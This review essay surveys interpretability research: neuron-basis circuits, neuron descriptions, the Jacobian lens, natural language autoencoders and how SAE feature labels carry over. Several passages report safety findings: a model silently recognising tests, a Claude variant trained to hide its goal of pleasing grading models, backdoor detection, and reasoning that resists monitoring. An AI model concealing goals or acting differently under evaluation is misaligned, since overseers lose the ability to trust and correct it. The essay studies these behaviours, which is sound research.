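Earlier studies found that circuits made of neurons needed far more units than circuits made of SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this gap came from testing the wrong units. The earlier studies treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the activations of the hidden units, which are the input to the layer's last matrix, the down projection.

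In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied, a neuron multiplies two readings of the layer's input $x$:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's input weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first factor is a gate that stays close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is strongly negative. The neuron then adds $h$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. Suppose only one neuron in a layer is active, with $h = 3$ and $w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.4)$. The list of activations has one nonzero entry, but the layer's output, $(1.5, −0.6, 1.2)$, has three. A circuit whose nodes are output coordinates therefore needs all three to capture this one neuron.

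Arora and colleagues suggest that individual neurons matter to the computation in a way that the coordinates of the output do not, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU units with the inputs (1, −1) give (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by a quarter turn gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This dependence on individual neurons could lead training to align meaningful quantities with them.

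The group tested this on subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark from Marks and colleagues' work on SAE circuits. Each example pairs a phrase such as "The parents" with "The parent", and the measure $m$ is how much the model prefers the correct verb form to the other. The harder templates put a second noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four templates, they used 300 pairs to choose the most important units and 40 more to test the resulting circuit. They fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value and calculated

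$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2.9 and nothing 0.5, the faithfulness is 2.4/2.5, or 0.96. They also did the reverse and fixed only the circuit's units. If it contains everything that matters, the corresponding score should be close to zero.

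They first chose the units with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. This corrects the Austin example, where a single gradient gave "Texas" an effect of 2 instead of 1. The gradient is 0 over half of the range from 0 to 2 and 1 over the rest, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the range of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. But the method is noisy in deep models, and it took ten backward passes in these experiments.

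Their other method, RelP, takes one backward pass through a linear stand-in for the model. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the value of $\sigma$ inside each SiLU. The score of a unit $v$ is then

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

averaged over the pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$. A neuron with strength 2.0 on "The parents", 0.5 on "The parent" and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.45.

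Products need one more rule, because multiplying each factor by its gradient counts the product twice. If $g \cdot x = 2$ and $u \cdot x = 0.5$, then $\sigma$ and the neuron's activation are both about 0.88. Each factor would get 0.88 in credit, which adds up to twice the activation. RelP halves the gradients, so each factor gets 0.44 and the credit adds up to the activation. The stand-in is only for choosing units, and the final tests use the original model.

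Switching from MLP outputs to activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features from Llama Scope. RelP closed the remaining gap, and Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect scores with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token position where it appeared. The SAE circuits could include reconstruction errors as extra units, so the comparison did not penalize SAEs for missing information. Further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope supported the same conclusion, directly challenging that suite on the models it was built for.

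The result differs from that of Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, where thresholded neurons scored well below both CLTs and per-layer transcoders, but the two papers ran different tests. Ameisen and colleagues kept the strongest activations on every token, whatever the text was about. Arora and colleagues ran an easier test, choosing neurons for their effect on one grammatical decision and holding the others at their averages. Their main comparison, which left out transcoders, shows that neurons can match SAEs at isolating a simple behavior, but it doesn't show whether neurons match CLTs at explaining an arbitrary prompt.

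They did repeat one of Anthropic's case studies for CLTs, in which a model has to identify the state a city is in and then that state's capital. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. A group can therefore sometimes get this kind of explanation without first training a dictionary.

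### How many jobs a neuron has

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people usually can. A neuron's activation can be positive on some inputs and negative on others, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "neuron pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

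Two studies from 2023 had found neurons far less interpretable. Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons qualified as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

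Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions with less capacity learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated concepts together. A famous circuit had seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons, but Cammarata found nothing later in the network that uses the combination.

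Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures in language models form when a neuron grows from one meaning into neighboring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate the finished neuron would look arbitrary, but its training history explains them. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

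The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the Goodfire team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

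For each neuron, the team then looked at which other neurons activate it and which use its output. It grouped these connections into "modes", each a distinct role in the computation. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron that responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. In a detection test, a language model used a description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron and was right 95% of the time. In a simulation test, it predicted the neuron's strength token by token, for strong activations only, and the predictions replaced the real values. Removing a neuron raises the loss of the model being studied, and the predictions undid 73% of the increase that good predictions could undo. Agents could also write texts that activated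 neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is inflated because the comparison passages were random. A vague description can separate texts about Colorado from random ones but fail to separate them from texts about Utah. Simulation is stricter because it tests how strongly the neuron responds to each token and whether the difference affects the model. Even in simulation, the descriptions cover only the strong activations.

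### What a neuron adds to the model

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) approaches the same problem through a neuron's output. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so what it adds may be easier to understand than the variety of texts that activate it. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

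The researchers read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates a vector from inside the model into words from its vocabulary. To build it, researchers run text through the model and calculate, at many token positions, how small changes at a layer affect the later computation. They average the results, called Jacobians, to get one linear map for each layer.

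Some positions give very noisy results, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations into clusters and calculate a separate Jacobian for each. Their J++ lens learns how much weight to give each cluster and mostly discards the noisy ones. Suppose one entry of the map is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three clusters of equal size and −5 in a noisy fourth. The simple average is −0.5, but without the noisy cluster it is 1.0. The result is still one linear map per layer, so users of the original lens can switch without changing the rest of their code. In the tests, the J++ lens was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

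Shone and Dunlap used the original lens to examine three standard objections to neurons: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

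*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, without labeled examples. The paper reports that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods.

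Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in SAEs. Going back to neurons removes the need to train a dictionary, but a classifier is usually still the better choice for a researcher who has labels and a definite target. Neurons are more attractive when labels are scarce or the target is unknown. For example, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model to find those behind hidden behaviors such as backdoors. They also studied models that others had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

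### Counting jobs and counting neurons

The estimate of 90% depends on what counts as one job. The "John" neuron has two jobs if we count by the texts that activate it, one in computer security and one in the Bible, but only one if we count by what it writes. The 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap is narrower because it only concerns contributing two concepts at once, and a neuron could contribute different concepts on different texts without ever doing that. These numbers all favor neurons, but they don't confirm each other because they measure different things.

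Cammarata warns against taking any single score too seriously. The share of neurons with one function depends on the threshold for weak activations and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related meanings, but a stricter judge might count several functions. The tools also mistakenly gave some neurons a second function. The Titanic neuron often predicts that "boat" comes next, which a tool that examines only earlier text will miss.

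There is also a dispute about how sparse the neurons are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the Goodfire experiment kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose, but left each layer's shared expert, which works on every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, the experiment kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

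The post repeats the measurement on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In every family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose sharply.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
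|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 235 features per token, but it missed about a fifth of the MLP layers' output. Working with neurons directly avoids such errors, and the circuits of about 200 neurons show that the account can also be short, as long as the question is narrow enough to pick out the neurons that matter.

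The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that a neuron's strongest activations fell on a few distinct tokens only when the analysis was limited to tokens the router had sent to that neuron's expert. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the grouping. The post leaves open whether this applies to Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on token identity.

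In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also objects that results on ordinary text are not enough, because interpretability should help people predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings that make models behave strangely, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt.

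This seems to be the most serious objection for safety. Even if loss rises by 2.9% on average, the model could fail badly on rare inputs, where weak activations might matter more. The probing experiments showed the same risk for SAEs, whose reconstructions did almost no harm on familiar prompts but considerably more on new ones. Neurons have no reconstruction error, but ignoring their weak activations or trusting a short description introduces a different error.

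Researchers have started to look for smaller units inside neurons that mix concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare a neuron's weights with every word in the model's vocabulary. A neuron with one clear concept tends to give a few words extreme scores and the rest ordinary ones, so its scores have high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, uses this signal to optimize rotations of the weights. It works without text or running the model, so researchers don't have to choose a dataset, but it adds a new decomposition on top of the neurons.

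Neurons also cover only the MLP layers. They don't explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another, and RelP freezes the attention patterns just as attribution graphs do. A neuron circuit for the "Aunt Sally" prompt would therefore have the same gap as the original CLT graph. The residual stream also contains much that doesn't come from neurons, so finding out what is present at a given point still requires a probe, a lens, an SAE or another method that reads the whole activation.

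### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes a whole activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and uses the explanation to approximate the activation.

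As with an SAE, the training objective is the squared error between the original and the reconstruction. The difference is that text replaces the list of active features. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

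Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in this form. The team therefore begins with supervised training, in which Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes text and the two copies learn to translate between the summaries and the matching activations. This typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The reconstructor then keeps learning from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its earlier style. The NLAs in the study reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

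The objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. Changing an explanation can also change the model's behavior in a predictable way. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the NLA's explanation indicated that it already planned to end with "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the change succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

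NLAs have been most useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations kept mentioning the user's supposed first language long before the model switched, which led the team to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with answers in the original language. On safety tests, NLAs also found signs that the model recognized a test when its written answer didn't mention one. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

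The explanations also contain many false details. On a text about Korean history, an NLA's explanation cited a historical source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable, and so are those that recur over neighboring tokens. In one case, a faulty calculator returned 492, but the model reported 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and the team's attribution graphs supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

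In one comparison, NLAs did clearly better than SAEs. AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an implanted flaw. Made-up documents about an invented research paper had taught the model which answers grading models wrongly preferred, and it gave those answers while hiding the reason. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. Both tools were trained on general text that did not include these documents. However, the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents, while the SAE learned only from activations.

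The depth of the activation also mattered. An NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned the grading model's errors, but one at two-thirds of the model's depth did not, although it often mentioned individual preferences. Anyone who publishes an NLA therefore has to choose a layer without knowing which questions its users will ask. Gemma Scope solved this problem by covering every layer.

An NLA can replace an SAE for some purposes but a transcoder for almost none, because it describes what an activation contains, not how the model computed it. An SAE's encoder is too simple to make up a quotation, but an NLA is a large network that nobody fully understands, and it could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

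### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that its goals had changed. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also studies how models think and generalize, at more than one level of detail.

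Part of the reason is that reading what models write has become a less dependable way to supervise them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was representing internally when it acted.

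These are reasons to change goals, and they would apply even if CLTs were the best possible decomposition method. They don't show that neurons or NLAs are better. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, though partly because SAEs had done poorly in its tests. A suite can lose users in either case. People who switch methods still want the same kind of explanation from a different tool, while those who change goals may no longer need a complete set of features for every layer, however good it is.

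Anthropic, where the alternatives have developed fastest, also still uses SAEs, though in a smaller role. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE, in *Circuits Updates*, as part of the company's fellowship program. The NLA study used SAE features to check whether its explanations were plausible.

### What has to be redone for a new model

None of these tools comes free with a new model, but they differ greatly in cost.

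| Tool | Work for each new model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs or transcoders | Train the dictionaries, then label the features | Each layer and site that has a dictionary |
| Neurons | No training; describe the neurons | All MLP layers |
| Jacobian lens | Average Jacobians over many token positions | One linear map per layer |
| NLA | Train two copies of the model in two stages | One layer |

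Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Anthropic estimated that a CLT for the smaller Gemma 2 9B would take longer, at 3,844 hours, though it would cover every MLP layer. The computation needed to use an NLA is a greater obstacle than the training. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million, and the team considers much longer transcripts impractical.

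An NLA is also tied more closely to its model than a dictionary is, because both halves start as copies of that model. The team found that NLAs seemed to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, but did not study this carefully. A separately trained model would need a new NLA, trained from copies of that model. The Jacobian lens is much easier to replace, but its maps also come from one model's computations.

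A new model comes with its own neurons, but they have to be described again. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version adds "John", and there is no reason to expect the neuron with that number in a Qwen model to do the same. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users. This collection resembles a suite without the trained weights, and its explanations won't carry over to a tenth model. Neuron descriptions still have an advantage over feature labels, because retraining an SAE can replace every feature in it, while the neurons stay the same for as long as the model does. A better way of studying neurons can therefore build on the old descriptions.

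## What carries over when the method changes

A model's neurons stay the same whichever method researchers use to study it, but a dictionary's features exist only in that dictionary. A group that has worked for a year with Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B might then want transcoders, which the suite lacks for that model. How much of the group's earlier work applies to the new dictionaries varies a lot between parts of the suite.

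| Part of the suite | What the group can reuse | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very little | Train every new dictionary |
| Stored activations | Those from places the new method reads or writes | Collect the rest |
| Training code | Data handling and logging | The architecture and the loss |
| Labels | Some, if a new feature closely matches an old one | Label the other features |
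| Feature pages | The layout and the sample texts | Record where each new feature is active |
| Benchmarks | The datasets and many of the tests | Tests that assume a particular kind of dictionary |
| Findings | The prompts, hypotheses and expected effects | Find the relevant features and test them again |

A group can sometimes use stored activations to compute others that it didn't save. For example, a transcoder needs the input of an MLP layer. The residual stream after the layer is the stream before it plus the layer's output. If the group saved the stream after the layer and the layer's output for the same tokens, it can subtract the output from the stream and apply the layer's normalization to get the input without running the model again.

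Benchmarks mostly carry over too. *SAEBench* (2025) combines eight kinds of test for SAEs, including sparse probing, automatic labeling, feature absorption and the removal of unwanted knowledge. Its probing datasets work with any set of units. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with eight transcoders on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used on SAEs, and neurons did as well or better on every model.

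However, a test designed for one method can give the wrong impression of another. When Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the benchmark to 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neurons separated the examples almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988, but did not represent the phrases. In the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder features were active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neurons almost never were.

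### Matching old features to new ones

The group could try to save its labels by finding the new feature most similar to each old one. The cheapest way is to compare decoder directions. If $d_i$ is the direction of old feature $i$ and $d'_j$ that of new feature $j$, both with length 1, their cosine similarity and the best old match for $j$ are

$$s_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j, \qquad m(j) = \arg\max_i\, s_{ij}$$

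The new feature takes the label of $m(j)$ if the similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7. Several new features can take the same label under this rule. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs each old feature with at most one new feature and maximizes the total similarity.

Another option is to run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate their features' activations. This directly measures whether the features respond to the same things, but *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of data, whereas comparing decoders takes none.

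None of these rules works well when a feature splits in two. For example, the new dictionary might replace a feature labeled "sports", with direction (1, 0), with "baseball" at (0.8, 0.6) and "football" at (0.8, −0.6).

- Both new features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old one, so both take the label "sports", which is true but too broad.
- One-to-one matching gives the label to only one of them. The other has no match, or ends up with an unrelated feature.
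- Suppose that 10 of 100 passages are about sports, six about baseball and four about football, and that a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. The old feature's correlation is 0.76 with "baseball" and 0.61 with "football", so a threshold of 0.7 keeps only "baseball".

The more parts an old direction splits into, the less similar it is to each one. If the old direction is the average of $n$ perpendicular new ones, its cosine similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. A good label can therefore go unmatched even though the new dictionary covers everything it described.

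Matching features across methods is also limited by where each dictionary reads and writes. An SAE on an MLP layer's output and a transcoder for the same layer both write to that output, so their decoders are comparable. Comparing their encoders directly makes no sense because they read different vectors. Dictionaries at different places in a model are even harder to match. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) instead traces features through an MLP layer by measuring how much the layer changes each one, and uses decoder similarity only as a baseline.

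### How well two dictionaries agree

A useful baseline for how many labels carry over to a new method is how many carry over when only the random starting weights change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

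Only 42% of the features were shared between the SAEs. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features that had a counterpart in another SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The missing features were often easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its nearest partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short strings inside longer words. Another feature, for abbreviated place names in legal citations, was paired with one for punctuation at a similarity of 0.44. Two pairs with higher similarity did match: both features were about percent signs in the pair at 0.75, and about adverbs of frequency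 in the pair at 0.97. These pairs are hand-picked, but they suggest that 0.7 is a sensible threshold.

Later work found more agreement in some settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and found that each feature of one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The SAEs were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, and only the decoders had to match for a feature to count as reappearing. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the stricter rule on transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

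| Dictionaries that differ only in seed | Features in each | What has to match | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, Pythia 160M | 32K | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| SAEs, Llama 3 8B | 131K | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| SAEs, GPT-2 | 16K | Decoder | About 75% on average |
| Transcoders, Gemma 3 4B | 32K | Encoder and decoder | About 30% |
| Transcoders, Gemma 3 4B | 1M | Encoder and decoder | About 2% |

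These percentages depend on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser count, based on decoders, and a stricter one that includes encoders. The choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching seems to matter much less, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two gave nearly identical sets of matched features.

Larger dictionaries agree less under any of these rules. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs trained with different seeds shared 91.8% of their features at a dictionary size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. They also found that agreement fell with more active features, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. Labels from the large, modern dictionaries that people most want to publish are therefore the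 least likely to fit a replacement.

The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed. This probably contributes to the good matches between features in neighboring layers, so a group that trains its own replacement suite shouldn't expect matches as good.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether larger SAEs converge on one correct list of features. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

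Their first method, stitching, adds one feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature added new information. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used decoder similarity to predict the result, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. These thresholds are far apart, and anyone who transfers labels automatically has to choose one too.

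Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of them responded to "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was missing something that relabeling its features could not have supplied.

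Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features from the smaller ones. A small SAE might have one feature for "blue" and one for "square", while a large SAE has a single feature for blue squares, because training rewards activating fewer features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four parts per feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

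They concluded that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task. So even a better SAE of the same general type may divide the same activations differently from the one a suite was built on, and both can be useful. The old labels are still correct, but they describe parts that the new dictionary doesn't have.

### Which labels are worth saving

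Features that reappear across runs also matter more than those that rarely do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features (those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs) and of unstable features (at most 5%). They removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. Even so, removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

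The labels of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. An owner with only one SAE could therefore roughly guess which labels will last. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that how closely other features crowd around a feature is another clue.

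Together, the unstable features occupy a similar region of activation space in every run, though each run divides that region differently. They are therefore not pure noise. A claim that the model represents something within the region could still hold after retraining, even if a claim about a single feature, such as feature 157, does not.

A match in direction still doesn't guarantee that the label is right. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes matched features in an image model, DINOv2, and compares the effects on the output. More pairs pass this test in layer 11 than in layer 6. It is still unknown whether a feature that passes also keeps its label, because checking this would require more detailed image annotations.

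Automatic labels are lost when their dictionary is replaced, but new ones are cheap. At 200 dollars per million features, labeling a new dictionary of 32,000 costs less than seven dollars. The real loss is the work that people did by hand: checked labels, groups of related features, and published results that refer to features by number. For these, matching is a good way to produce a short list of candidates, which someone then has to check.

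### From transcoder features to neurons

Switching between transcoders and neurons is a special case, because many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two by both encoder and decoder. In the Gemma 3 4B layer they studied most closely, 78% of the neurons had a match in a transcoder with 32,000 features, and 93% had a match in one with 256,000 features.

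Many of the transcoder features that reappear after retraining with a new seed are copies of neurons already in the model. With 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were copies. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those were copies.

This makes it easier to move labels between neurons and features, but it still isn't quite safe, because a feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. A feature's label will tend to be too narrow for the neuron, and the neuron's label may be too broad for the feature.

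### Findings that survived a change of method

A finding can remain useful after its dictionary is replaced if researchers can state it without feature numbers. A well-known example is how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic first traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and found an intermediate step for Texas. Hanna and colleagues found the same step in Gemma 2 2B with a different CLT. Neuronpedia also has a graph of the prompt made with Gemma Scope's older per-layer transcoders.

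Arora and colleagues then repeated the study with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 of these with especially clear descriptions, which fell into six groups that match Anthropic's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

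They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. Changing its strength alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the model changed along with the method. But the intermediate step has appeared with two kinds of unit in three models, and interventions supported it each time, so I trust it more than any individual feature label.

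In the neuron study, Arora and colleagues also reused neuron descriptions from a 2024 project that had nothing to do with this way of finding circuits. They could use the descriptions as they were because the neurons hadn't changed.

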